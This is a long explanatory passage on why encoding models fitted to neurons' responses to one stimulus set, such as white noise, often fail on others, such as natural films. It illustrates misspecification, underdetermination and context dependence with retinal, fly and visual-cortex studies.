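# Why a model that fits a system's responses to one set of stimuli can fail on others

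## What fitting a model to responses shows, and three reasons it may not carry over

Scientists often study a system by presenting it with inputs, recording the outputs and fitting a mathematical function that links the two. Engineers call this system identification. In sensory neuroscience, the system is usually a nerve cell in the eye, ear or brain. The inputs are images or sounds, and the output is the rate at which the cell fires electrical pulses, called spikes. AI developers do something similar when they run a classifier or language model on test inputs and infer from the results how it will behave in use.

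A function fitted this way may accurately predict responses to new inputs that resemble those used for fitting, but fail on inputs of another kind. Sensory neuroscience offers unusually direct evidence about such failures, because an experimenter can show two kinds of stimulus to the same cell and score the same model on both.

The stimulus set, the collection of inputs shown in an experiment or test, is always a sample. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues (2017) note in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* that an experimenter could in principle characterise a neuron completely by presenting every possible stimulus, but there are far too many. Even small images come in more varieties than any laboratory could show. Researchers therefore present a rich subset and fit an encoding model, a function that takes a stimulus and returns a predicted response. The model's parameters do not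 represent synapses or ion channels. Meyer and colleagues consider the true test of the model to be whether it predicts responses to stimuli that were not used to fit it.

### Encoding models and their scores

Most encoding models of neurons begin with a receptive field, the part and pattern of the stimulus that changes the neuron's response. In a model this becomes a list of weights, one for each pixel (or each sound frequency) at each moment of the recent past. Multiplying every stimulus value by its weight and adding the results gives a single number, large when the stimulus resembles the pattern of weights and near zero when it does not. The number can be negative, whereas a firing rate cannot, and a cell needs a millisecond or two to recover after each spike, which caps the rate. The linear-nonlinear model, or LN model, deals with both limits by passing the sum through a fixed curve:

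r̂ = f(k · s) = f(k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + … + kₙsₙ)

Here s is the list of stimulus values, k the list of weights, f the curve and r̂ the predicted firing rate.

To find the weights, experimenters often use white noise, a random stimulus whose values are independent across space and time. They average the snippets of noise that came just before each spike. If the neuron follows an LN form, this spike-triggered average recovers the pattern of k, provided that the stimuli favour no direction in the space of possible stimuli and that the curve f is not symmetric. Meyer and colleagues broke the first condition in a two-dimensional simulation. They kept the simulated neuron the same but replaced Gaussian stimulus values along one axis with uniform ones, and the average no longer pointed along the true filter.

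Under good conditions, the LN model predicts responses well. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, Demb and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of a guinea pig ganglion cell, one of the retina's output cells. The experimenters fitted the model to 100 seconds of the cell's responses to a flickering spot of light, then showed the cell a short new stretch of flicker 20 times. The model explained 81 percent of the variance in the spike rate averaged over those 20 repeats.

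Figures of this kind come from more than one formula, and the choice matters later. The coefficient of determination, R², compares the model's errors with the spread of the responses:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the response)

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that always predicts the average response, and negative for one that does worse than that. The correlation coefficient measures only how closely predictions and responses follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Multiplying all the predictions by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the correlation but can greatly lower R².

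Noise complicates both scores. A neuron rarely responds in exactly the same way to two showings of one stimulus, and no function of the stimulus alone can predict the difference. The explainable variance is the part of the response variance that a perfect model could predict, which excludes this trial-to-trial noise. Sahani and Linden (2002), working on auditory cortex, developed a method for estimating how much of it a model captures, using repeated presentations of the same stimulus. Averaging N responses to the same stimulus leaves the stimulus-driven variance unchanged and divides the noise variance by N, so the experimenter can measure the variance before and after averaging and solve for both unknowns. If single responses have a variance of 10 and the average of 20 responses has a variance of 4.3, the stimulus-driven variance is 4 and the noise variance is 6, since 4 + 6/20 = 4.3. A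 model that accounts for 3 units of variance then has an R² of only 0.30 on single responses, but it captures 75 percent of the explainable variance.

The correction is essential when comparing a model's fit on two stimulus sets. If a neuron responds weakly to one set, its data for that set will be noisier, and the raw R² will be lower even if the model is just as good.

### Held-out and out-of-domain tests

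A model with many weights can fit chance features of its data, so researchers test it on data they didn't use for fitting. In a held-out test, those data come from the same stimulus set as the fitting data. Cross-validation repeats this test, leaving out a different segment each time and averaging the scores. An out-of-domain test, which many papers call "out-of-distribution", uses a kind of stimulus or a context that was absent from the fitting data. The guinea-pig result came from a held-out test. The flicker was new, but it had the same average brightness and contrast as the flicker used for fitting.

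In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) distinguish three levels of generalization. At the lowest level, a model predicts new measurements of the responses to stimuli it was fitted on. At the next, it predicts responses to new stimuli from the same population, such as a fresh sample of natural photographs. The strictest test uses stimuli from a different population. They argue that claims about a model extend "to the extent that its predictions generalize", and that the population the test stimuli come from sets the scope of the claim.

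Kriegeskorte and Douglas use a decoder, a model that infers the stimulus from brain activity, to illustrate the danger of skipping a level. Suppose a researcher trains a decoder to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs using activity in the retina. It will probably succeed on new recordings of the same pictures, because any two different pictures produce different retinal activity. That success is no evidence that the retina separates cats from dogs. Testing that requires pictures of different cats and dogs, and they expect the retinal decoder to fail on those. Training on more pictures does not solve the problem if the researcher still tests the decoder on the pictures it was trained on.

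The lowest level is sometimes enough, as when a study of how motor cortex represents the five fingers includes all five. Vision studies can't be exhaustive in this way because there is no fixed list of possible visual stimuli.

Applied strictly, the rule would forbid much ordinary science. Kriegeskorte and Douglas acknowledge that researchers in low-level vision commonly record from a few subjects and assume that the results hold for others. These researchers rely on prior knowledge instead of testing more subjects. That is reasonable when the knowledge is good, but the claim then depends on that knowledge as well as on the experiment.

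Many functions fit any finite set of measurements, so predicting responses to untested stimuli requires an assumption. Suppose a curve passes through all the responses measured at stimuli s₁ to s_N. Adding the term c(s − s₁)(s − s₂)…(s − s_N) gives a curve that fits equally well, because the term is zero at every measured stimulus. With a suitable c, the new curve can take any value at a given untested stimulus. Ruling out the unwanted curves requires assuming, for instance, that responses change smoothly or follow an LN form. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* applies the point to the tuning curve, a plot of a neuron's average response against one stimulus property, such as the orientation of a bar of light. The curve describes responses to the bars used in the experiment. Concluding that the neuron encodes orientation in general assumes that the curve keeps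 its shape in surroundings where nobody measured it. A held-out test also requires an assumption, but a mild one, that the data used for fitting and the data held out come from the same source. A random split ensures this, but there is no comparable method for stimuli of a new kind.

An extrapolation can go wrong in at least three ways. The form of the model may be wrong (misspecification), several models may fit the data (underdetermination), or the response may depend on something the experiment held fixed (context dependence).

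### Misspecification: the best fit moves with the stimuli

Suppose that a neuron's response is exactly r = s + s³, with no noise, and that a researcher fits a straight line to it. The stimuli follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The best line passes through the origin, and its slope is the average of s·r divided by the average of s². For a Gaussian, the average of s² is σ² and the average of s⁴ is 3σ⁴. The slope is therefore

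(σ² + 3σ⁴) / σ² = 1 + 3σ²

The fitted slope depends on σ. It is 1.75 at σ = 0.5 and 13 at σ = 2, so a researcher who uses weak stimuli and one who uses strong stimuli will publish different slopes for the same neuron, though neither has miscalculated.

| Line | Stimuli in the test | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 1.75, fitted at σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.5 (held-out) | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Slope 1.75, fitted at σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 (out-of-domain) | 0.16 | 0.80 |
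| Slope 13, refitted at σ = 2 | σ = 2 (held-out) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The model's held-out score of 0.89 would satisfy most experimenters, but the same model scores only 0.16 over the wider range of stimuli. Refitting it to that range raises the score to 0.64. No straight line can do better, because the response curves too much over the wider range. The example contains no noise, so all the variance is explainable, and whatever the model fails to explain is due to its having the wrong form.

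A higher held-out score would not have shown that the line works for stronger stimuli either, because almost any smooth response looks straight over a narrow enough range. With very weak stimuli (σ = 0.1), the cubic term almost vanishes, the best slope is 1.03 and the held-out R² is above 0.999. At σ = 2, that line has an R² of about 0.10, lower than that of the line with the poorer held-out score.

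The correlation column shows how a score can hide the failure. Both lines have a correlation of 0.80 at σ = 2 because the predictions of one are a multiple of the predictions of the other. A paper that reported only correlations would show a modest fall from 0.94 to 0.80 and no gain from refitting. Meyer and colleagues note that correlation has an advantage when the question is how a firing rate rises and falls over time and its overall size doesn't matter. Someone who claims to predict the rate itself needs R² or a similar measure.

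Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, split any response into the best linear fit, a systematic remainder they call the nonlinearity, and noise. When the nonlinearity is not zero, the slope of the best fit depends on how the inputs are distributed, even with unlimited data. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) attributes this to the combination of a wrong model and the distribution of the inputs. If the true relation is a straight line, the best line is the same however the inputs are distributed. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the argument from straight lines to regression in general, so a curved model of the wrong shape has the same problem.

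When a stimulus has many dimensions, a linear fit can also give weight to dimensions that have no effect on the response. Meyer and colleagues simulated auditory neurons with known receptive fields, gave some of them a squared or cubed response above a threshold, and fitted linear models. The sounds were either human speech or "ripples", which are modulated regularly in time and frequency. With both kinds of sound, the fitted receptive field could extend over frequencies and delays that didn't affect the simulated neuron, because parts of the sound outside the true field correlated with the square or cube of parts inside it. How far the fitted field extended depended on the sounds, so an experimenter who compared the fits for speech and ripples might well conclude, wrongly, that the neuron had changed its tuning.

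A more flexible model can avoid the wrong assumption and still fail on new stimuli. An LN model with a free curve f could in principle capture s + s³ exactly. But at σ = 0.5 nearly all the stimuli lie between −1.5 and 1.5, while at σ = 2 about 45 percent lie outside that range. The fitting data do not constrain the curve there, so many shapes would fit equally well.

### Underdetermination: equal fits that part company later

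Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal on every trial in the fitting data, as the brightnesses of two neighbouring patches of a smooth image nearly are. Only x₁ drives the response, so r = x₁. If a researcher fits r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, any pair of weights that sums to 1 predicts these responses perfectly. These pairs include the correct one, (1, 0), but also (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), the last of which puts all the weight on an input with no effect.

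Now the stimuli change, and the two inputs become independent with equal variance. For weights that sum to 1, the score works out as

R² = 1 − 2w₂²

The pair (1, 0) still scores 1, but (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5 and (0, 1) scores −1, which is worse than always guessing the average. All three had a held-out R² of 1 beforehand. The held-out test is less useful as a warning here than it was for the straight line, where a score of 0.89 was at least a sign that the line might be missing something. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either, because x₁ equals x₂ in every new trial.

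Perfect correlation is an idealisation, but near-perfect correlation causes almost the same problem. If the two inputs correlate at 0.99, the entirely wrong pair (0, 1) has a held-out R² of 0.98. In recordings with ordinary noise and limited data, that gap of 0.02 would be hard to detect.

Fitting software still returns one answer, which depends on the fitting method. Researchers with many weights to fit and little data usually add a penalty that favours some solutions over others. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, so among pairs that sum to 1 it favours (0.5, 0.5). The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is the same for every pair of non-negative weights that sums to 1, so it cannot choose among them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe the same behaviour in brain imaging, where the lasso may pick arbitrarily between two measurement sites that carry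 the same signal. Meyer and colleagues recommend penalties because they tend to improve predictions on held-out data, but this improvement does not mean that the penalty has chosen the correct weights.

In a brain-imaging example from Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a small region of cortex responds only to faces, but the encoding model describes each image by a list of things in the scene that doesn't include faces. The model can still predict the region's responses well if those things tend to appear in pictures with faces. Its weights would then wrongly suggest that the region responds to the surroundings. The predictions would probably fail on images that show faces without the usual scenery, or the scenery without faces. Such images are also the remedy, because they separate the effect of faces from that of the scenery. To design them, the experimenter has to suspect which inputs varied together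 in the original set.

Experiments of this sort can't solve a related problem. The features in two lists can be mixtures of each other, so any prediction built from one list can also be built from the other. If the weights are fitted without a penalty, the two models agree on every possible stimulus. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call it the "feature fallacy" to treat the success of such a model as proof that the brain uses its particular features. The model's predictions still carry over to new stimuli in this case, but that interpretation is unsupported.

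### Context dependence: the response changes with what the experiment held fixed

Even if a model has the right form and the data determine its weights uniquely, it can fail because the system itself responds differently under other conditions. Suppose the response is r = g·s, where the gain g depends on a background variable, such as how alert the animal is or how bright the room is. If the experiment holds that variable fixed at a level where g = 1, the researcher finds r = s, with an R² of 1 on held-out data.

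Elsewhere the background is different, and the gain can change with it. If the gain doubles, the model's R² falls to 0.75. If it halves, R² falls to 0, and at a quarter of the original gain, R² is −8. The correlation between predictions and responses is exactly 1 in each case because they are still proportional.

A background variable that drifts during the experiment causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose g is 1 on half of the trials and 2 on the other half, and nobody records which. The best single slope is 1.5, with an R² of 0.90. The same stimulus now produces different responses on different trials, and the usual calculation of explainable variance treats that difference as noise. The model then appears to capture all the explainable variance.

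Real neurons do something close to this. The review *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits in the visual cortex* describes recordings from head-fixed rodents that could run on a ball or disk. When the animal runs, or its pupils widen, neurons in primary visual cortex respond more strongly to the same images. They keep their preferred orientation during running, as a pure gain would imply. But responses increase more in neurons that prefer fine detail, so one number g is too simple. An encoding model fitted to a resting mouse would underestimate the responses of a running one. The effect also differs between species. *Running modulates primate and rodent visual cortex differently* reports that in marmosets on a treadmill, the changes that accompanied running were small and tended slightly towards suppression.

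Running leaves no trace in the image, so no model that takes only the image as input can account for it. In other cases the background variable is the recent history of the stimulus, and its effect is called adaptation. Carandini and colleagues show a neuron in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the retina and the cortex, responding to a drifting pattern of stripes whose contrast jumps from 31 to 100 percent. A linear receptive field measured before the jump predicts larger and slower responses than the neuron gives afterwards, because within roughly a tenth of a second the neuron has reduced its gain and shortened the time over which it sums its input. Similarly, in *Contrast Gain Control in Auditory Cortex*, experimenters played sequences of chords with the same average loudness but three different spreads of loudness, and fitted LN models to the responses. According to Meyer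 and colleagues, a model whose gain depends on recent contrast can account for how auditory cortical neurons rescale their responses.

Context dependence and misspecification are harder to distinguish when a system adapts. If a model takes in enough stimulus history and has a suitable form, the "context" becomes part of its input, and a failure to adapt becomes a fault in the model. In practice, both causes have the same effect, a fitted filter that changes when the stimuli change. Researchers disagreed over this point in the case of the fly neuron H1, which responds to motion across a wide field of view. Its gain adjusts rapidly when the range of stimulus velocities changes, and researchers had interpreted this as the neuron matching itself to its surroundings. Borst, Flanagin and Sompolinsky argued in *Adaptation without parameter change* that a standard type of motion detector can produce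 such gain control with all its parameters fixed. On that account, a nonlinear system with fixed parameters looks adaptive when described with a linear filter.

Meyer and colleagues suggest separating the two by fitting the model to the same distribution of stimuli in different surroundings. If the fits differ, the stimuli used for fitting cannot be the reason.

Edelson, Setayeshgar and colleagues (2025), in *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation*, ran an experiment on H1 close to this design. In every 30-minute block, they moved the same pattern of light and dark in front of a blowfly through the same random sequence of velocities. Contrast drifted up and down within each block, changing over about half a second. Only the range of contrasts differed between blocks, with upper limits from 0.15 to 0.90. For each contrast, they computed the average velocity in the moments before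 a spike, which measures how the neuron responds to motion at that contrast. This response spans about 50 milliseconds, too short for the contrast to change much, so at a contrast of 0.25 the fly saw much the same thing in every block that reached that level.

The response to motion at a contrast of 0.25 was weaker when the block covered a wider range of contrasts. The main component of the response depended on the ratio of the current contrast to the block's upper limit, so the highest contrasts in each block always produced the strongest responses. A smaller component depended on the current contrast alone. Edelson and colleagues show the data from one fly and report replicating the results across eight. They always ran the blocks from the narrowest range to the widest, so the contrast range increased with time into the recording. Fatigue seems an unlikely explanation, because it would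 have to follow the ratio very closely to produce the same result, but the fixed order means it can't be ruled out.

Giving a model of H1 the current contrast as an extra input would correct its predictions within a block. But in the next block, the same motion at the same contrast would produce a different response, so the model would also need a record of contrasts going back well beyond the last half second.

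## Retinal ganglion cells under white noise and natural movies

Contrast also changes the filters of cells in the retina. Photoreceptors detect light and pass signals through several kinds of interneuron to the ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. ON ganglion cells respond when the middle of their receptive field gets brighter, and OFF cells when it gets darker. Experimenters can study a piece of retina kept alive in a dish, where they control every pixel that falls on it and where running, attention and other states of the animal don't affect the results.

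### Why a change of contrast calls for a new filter

The LN model scored 81 percent for the guinea pig cell, but the test was easy because the contrast stayed constant. Carandini and colleagues expect the model's performance to fall quickly if almost any aspect of the stimulus changes, and their main example is contrast.

If the contrast doubles while the average brightness stays the same, every deviation from the average doubles, and so does the weighted sum k · s. The model then predicts the rate that its curve f assigns to the doubled sum. But the real cell becomes less sensitive and sums light over a shorter time, as the geniculate neuron in the previous section did, so its response rises and falls sooner.

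A new curve could correct for a change in sensitivity. If the sensitivity halves, replacing f(x) with f(x/2) gives the right rates at the new contrast, but the wrong rates at the old one. Correcting the timing requires changing the filter k, because its weights determine how much the light from 50 milliseconds ago contributes to the single number that f acts on at each moment, and f cannot alter that contribution. In many cells the new filter works with the old curve, but in some the curve changes as well.

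Even a complete set of filters, one for each contrast, would not be enough to predict the response to a natural movie. Experimenters measure each filter at a constant contrast, but the contrast in a natural scene keeps changing. The model would therefore also need a rule for how fast the filter changes. Some experiments found that this change takes 10 to 100 milliseconds, while others found that it takes several seconds.

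Part of the change in timing may come from the model. The LN model has no separate term for the recovery period after each spike. Carandini and colleagues cite work by Pillow and Simoncelli suggesting that this recovery period could make the filter look narrower at high contrast even if how the cell sums light had not changed. Recordings of the voltage inside the cell, which do not depend on spikes, still show some narrowing, so the change is probably real but smaller than it appears in LN fits.

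A model that includes these adjustments can generalize to films. Carandini and colleagues describe one for cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus, which inherit much of their gain control from the retina. In it, local brightness and contrast set the gain and the summing time. The researchers estimated those effects from responses to drifting gratings, then held them fixed and fitted only the resting and maximal firing rates to responses to a Disney cartoon and to footage from a camera on a cat's head. A linear receptive field with the same two rates fitted predicted the timing of the responses but not their size. The model with gain control was more accurate, although the real responses were still briefer than it predicted.

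### The same ganglion cells under noise and a film

*Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared responses to noise and film in 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas. The researchers first showed a flickering checkerboard with squares 30 micrometres wide, then a film that moved across the retina to imitate eye movements. They sorted the cells into four groups. Midget cells have small receptive fields, while parasol cells have larger ones and respond faster. The "large OFF" group contains several kinds of cell with no known counterpart among primate cell types.

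They fitted two LN models to each cell, one to the noise and one to the film, with the same number of frames for each. The spatial filter was one bell-shaped region subtracted from another with the same centre. This matches the textbook description of a ganglion cell, in which light in the surround has the opposite effect to light in the centre. Each region had its own filter over time, and a curve converted the filters' combined output into a firing rate.

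For the transfer test, the researchers took a model fitted to one stimulus, kept its spatial filter fixed, and refitted its temporal filters and output curve to the other stimulus. They then compared this model with one fitted entirely to that other stimulus. The scores are correlations between the predictions and the response averaged over repeats.

| Cell type | Cells | Noise: model fitted to noise | Noise: loss with the film's spatial filter | Film: model fitted to film | Film: loss with the noise's spatial filter |
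|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

The largest loss was in OFF midget cells, whose correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.54. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that a suitably rescaled prediction can explain, so this share fell from about 55 to 29 percent. On the film, the share for the same cells fell much less, from about 53 to 46 percent. Differences in trial-to-trial noise do not explain the pattern, because the average response over odd repeats correlated at 0.77 with the average over even repeats under both stimuli.

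The test is lenient because refitting the temporal filters and the curve corrects for the changes in speed and sensitivity that a change of contrast produces, and any remaining error of scale doesn't affect a correlation. The losses therefore reflect only the use of the wrong spatial filter. Without recordings for the second stimulus, the model would have to be used without any refitting, and the losses would almost certainly be larger. The lenient test may be one reason why Vystrčilová and colleagues found a smaller gap on movies than Heitman and colleagues did in an earlier study of primate retina.

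The spatial filters had stronger surrounds under the film than under the noise in all four groups, and in midget cells they also had larger centres. The centres of parasol and large OFF cells did not change significantly in size. A second LN model, which replaced the bell-shaped regions with a free weight for each of 225 pixels, gave the same pattern except that large OFF centres shrank. Vystrčilová and colleagues attributed the shrinkage to noisy estimates, since the large OFF cells responded least reliably.

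### Whether the cells changed or the film left the filter uncertain

Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the cells adapt their spatial processing to the stimulus. Another explanation they consider is that a film constrains the fitted filter less tightly than noise does. Neighbouring points in a film tend to brighten and darken together, which is the previous section's problem of two nearly equal inputs. Errors in the fine detail of a filter fitted to the film would show up only under noise. The results are consistent with this, since in three of the four groups the filter fitted to the film did worse on noise than the filter fitted to noise did on the film.

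In a companion study of the same recordings, a film failed to determine part of a model. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, gave the LN model a second input, the spread of light intensities within the receptive field. They blurred the image by varying amounts before calculating this spread, to find which blur gave the best predictions. With the noise data, the best scale was 40 to 50 micrometres, close to the size of the bipolar cells that feed the ganglion cells. With the film data, no scale stood out, because the film had so little detail at this scale that blurring it away made hardly any difference.

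Vystrčilová and colleagues base their case for adaptation on the surround. They argue that if the filters fitted to noise were simply more accurate, those filters should show a clear surround, which is a well-established feature of ganglion cells. Because those filters do not, they infer that the cells do not engage the surround under noise.

White noise could also make an existing surround hard to detect. Suppose a surround covers 100 squares with a weight of −0.01 on each. If the squares vary independently with a variance of 1, the surround adds 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 to the variance of the weighted sum. If they all brighten and darken together, it adds (100 × 0.01)² = 1, a hundred times as much. The same fixed surround would therefore have a strong effect under a film and a faint one under noise. Sridhar and colleagues remark that white noise often fails to reveal proper surrounds. However,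 the model of Vystrčilová and colleagues describes the whole surround with a few numbers, which makes a faint one easier to detect than if each weight had to be estimated separately.

The form of the LN model may also contribute to the failure. An LN model responds only to the weighted average of the light, but many ganglion cells also respond to fine bright and dark stripes that average out to grey. Adding the spread of intensities to the model as a second input raised the correlation under noise by 8 to 9 percent on average in OFF midget and OFF parasol cells, 17 percent in ON parasol cells and 41 percent in large OFF cells. For a cell with such a nonlinearity, the best linear filter can change with the stimulus even if the cell does not. However, this is a poor explanation for the midget cells, which had the largest loss on noise and were the only group whose centres grew, because the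 second input did not improve the model's fit to them under the film.

Inserting the same short bursts of noise into both the film and the checkerboard, and fitting the filter only to the responses to those bursts, would help a lot to settle whether the cells changed. If the filters still differed, the cells must have changed. Vystrčilová and colleagues say that they had no such data, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest collecting them or switching often between the two stimuli. Because the film came second, any slow change in the isolated tissue would look like an effect of the film. Frequent switching would also remove this confound.

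The film was also 25 percent dimmer on average. Vystrčilová and colleagues argue that brightness cannot explain their result, because dimmer light weakens the surround and they found a stronger one. Dim light also enlarges centres, but mainly when vision switches from cones to rods, and neither stimulus was dark enough for that.

### Efficient coding as a reason to adapt

If ganglion cells do adapt, the efficient coding hypothesis could explain why. According to this hypothesis, neurons carry as much information as they can with limited resources, so they avoid sending the same information twice. Efficiency is especially important in the retina because, as Virgili and Marre (2025) note in *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, it must compress the signals of about 100 million photoreceptors into the spikes of about one million ganglion cells.

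The hypothesis predicts that the best filter for natural films differs from the best filter for white noise. In a natural film, power falls steeply as spatial frequency rises, roughly as 1/f², so broad patches of light and dark carry most of the variation. A surround subtracts the local average, which weakens these patches and flattens the spectrum, an effect called whitening. Fine detail in a film is so faint that random noise obscures it, and a larger centre averages out some of that noise. A white-noise stimulus already has a flat spectrum and plenty of fine detail, so the best filter for it has a small centre and no surround.

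Lesica and colleagues (2007) found that receptive fields in the cat's lateral geniculate nucleus had larger centres and stronger surrounds under natural movies than under white noise. Marmoset midget cells show the same combination, but the other three groups show only the stronger surround, perhaps because their centres are already large enough to average out fine detail.

Vystrčilová and colleagues then tested whether the stronger surrounds whiten the film, as the hypothesis proposes. They passed the film through each fitted filter and measured how much flatter its spectrum became. In three of the four groups the effect was negligible. In ON parasol cells, the filters fitted to the film removed 10 percent of the departure from a flat spectrum, and those fitted to noise removed 3 percent (the paper's discussion gives 13 and 5 percent). Artificial filters of the same size, designed for whitening,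 removed 88 percent. Even the ON parasol filters fitted to noise whitened the film more than any other group's filters fitted to the film, so cell type mattered more than the stimulus used for fitting.

This is strong evidence against whitening as the purpose of the extra surround in most of these cells, but weaker evidence against efficient coding in general. The retina may remove redundancy by other means, such as the firing threshold or small eye movements, and a linear filter captures neither. Virgili and Marre list several facts that efficient coding explains, including why there are separate ON and OFF cells and why OFF cells are smaller and more numerous than ON cells. They also point out that most efficient coding theories assume LN-like neurons, an assumption that fails for natural scenes.

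Efficient coding may also be built into the retina permanently, without any adjustment from one stimulus to the next. *Efficient coding of natural scenes improves neural system identification* (2023) starts with a model of how mouse retinal cells respond to noise and adds a component that has to encode natural scenes efficiently. The component improved predictions of the responses to noise, although the cells were shown no natural scenes during those recordings. It helped more than a version that used scrambled scenes, which keep the spatial frequencies of the originals but lose their edges.

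### Networks fitted to noise and to natural scenes

The studies of marmoset cells used only simple models. Almost ten years earlier, McIntosh, Maheswaranathan and colleagues had tested in *Deep Learning Models of the Retinal Response to Natural Scenes* (2017) whether a more complex model would generalize better from one type of stimulus to the other. They recorded salamander ganglion cells' responses to fine-grained white noise and to natural photographs that jittered as if the eye were moving. They fitted convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, set negative results to zero and pass the output to further layers. The networks had about 150,000 parameters, and the LN models had about 4,000.

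When fitted to noise alone, the networks predicted responses to natural scenes better than the LN models did. A third type of model, which also used each cell's recent spikes, did worst. Its output curve was exponential, and McIntosh and colleagues think shifts in the scenes' average brightness drove its predicted firing rates to unrealistic values.

The result suggests that overfitting is not the only cause of the LN model's failure. If the models had failed on natural scenes because they had fitted chance features of the noise recordings, the model with nearly 40 times as many parameters should have done worse. LN models also predicted responses to natural scenes poorly when McIntosh and colleagues fitted them to natural scenes, as one would expect if the models' form is wrong.

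Parameter counts are only a rough guide to overfitting, though. A network fitted to 25 minutes of data predicted held-out responses better than an LN model fitted to the full 60 minutes, so the LN model overfitted more despite having fewer parameters. The network reused its filters across the image and learned from all the recorded cells at once. Overfitting could therefore still explain some of the LN models' trouble with natural scenes. It is less of a concern in the marmoset study, where the spatial filters had about ten free parameters, fitted to roughly 100,000 frames, and still did not generalize.

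McIntosh and colleagues also produced two models that predicted responses to natural scenes about equally well but behaved differently when the contrast suddenly changed. The original network used only the previous 400 milliseconds of the stimulus. They then added a layer with a ten-second memory, and the new network adjusted its responses over several seconds after the contrast changed, as real ganglion cells do.

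Later work from the same laboratory tested networks on a wider range of stimuli. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) fitted some three-layer networks to salamander responses to natural scenes and others to responses to noise. They then showed the networks the flashes, gratings and moving bars that earlier experimenters had used to discover certain retinal behaviours. In one of these, the omitted-stimulus response, a regular series of flashes stops and some ganglion cells fire a burst when the next flash was due. Only the networks fitted to natural scenes reproduced this burst. The networks fitted to noise were also much worse at reproducing contrast adaptation and the tendency of stronger flashes to produce earlier responses. Both kinds of network reproduced the response to reversing gratings about equally well.

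Most of these tests compared a network with published descriptions of how ganglion cells behave. They were less strict than scoring predictions for the same cells under a new stimulus, but they covered many more kinds of stimulus than the marmoset study did.

To explain the difference, Maheswaranathan and colleagues calculated how much each internal unit contributed to a network's output. White noise mostly produced a single pattern of contributions, while natural scenes produced several. The patterns behind the omitted-stimulus response and contrast adaptation lay outside the range that noise covered, so fitting to noise gave the networks almost no information about them.

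The contrast result also bears on the marmoset cells. Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured adaptation in their networks as an experimenter would in a cell, by fitting LN models to the output at low and at high contrast. The fitted filter became faster at high contrast, although the network's weights stayed the same. In networks fitted to natural scenes, sensitivity also fell. An LN filter can therefore change with the stimulus even when the circuit is fixed, much as Borst and colleagues argued for the fly. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* (2022) reports that small changes to a natural image affect ganglion cells differently depending on the image. A convolutional network fitted to other, unaltered images could account for this, but an LN model cannot, because it applies the same filter to a small change whatever the image.

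A model fitted to natural scenes can still fail on other stimuli. The networks of Maheswaranathan and colleagues at first lacked retinal cells' known preference for an object that moves differently from its background. The jittering photographs had always moved as a whole, so the fitting data contained no such motion. New networks fitted to responses to films of swimming fish did show the preference. By contrast, in *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus* (2026), a deep network fitted only to natural films reproduced the known responses of retinal cells to moving bars and to "chirps", flickering lights that vary in frequency.

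Changes in overall brightness have required a different remedy. *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks* (2024) describes a test on 37 primate ganglion cells under checkerboard noise at three light levels, each ten times as bright as the one below. The researchers fitted networks at two levels and tested them at the third. A network whose first stage modelled how photoreceptors adapt to light could generalise to the third level.

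Virgili and Marre are more cautious about deep networks, whose generalisation they say can remain limited even after precautions against overfitting. They cite *Convolutional neural network models of the primate retina reveal adaptation*, by Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2024) of the Göttingen group. They also warn against inferring a mechanism from a successful network. In 2019, Tanaka and colleagues analysed a network that reproduced the omitted-stimulus response and proposed that the response arises where bipolar cells with different timing converge on one ganglion cell. Ebert and colleagues showed in 2024 that the correct timing of the response depends on an amacrine cell, another kind of interneuron, whose inhibitory synapses weaken with repeated use.

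## Primary visual cortex: models fitted to gratings and noise, tested on natural scenes

Signals from the retina's ganglion cells reach primary visual cortex, or V1, through the lateral geniculate nucleus. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many V1 neurons respond to bars and edges at a particular orientation. Simple cells respond only if the light and dark parts of the pattern fall in the right places. Complex cells also prefer an orientation, but they keep responding when the pattern shifts slightly. Signals are processed more before they reach V1 neurons than before they reach ganglion cells, so a model that predicts firing rate directly from the image can miss more of that processing.

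### What a grating experiment measures

Much of what neuroscientists know about V1 comes from gratings, patterns of stripes whose brightness L rises and falls smoothly across the screen:

L(x, y) = L₀ [1 + c · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ) + φ)]

L₀ is the average brightness and c is the contrast. The spatial frequency f is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, θ sets the orientation, and the phase φ determines where the bright stripes fall. An experimenter varies one of these while holding the others fixed and plots the average firing rate as a tuning curve. The curve peaks at the neuron's preferred orientation or spatial frequency.

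Gratings are good test stimuli for a linear system. Any image is a sum of gratings, so if a neuron computed a weighted sum of the light, its response to a photograph would be the sum of its responses to the gratings that make up the photograph. A complete set of grating measurements would then predict the response to every photograph.

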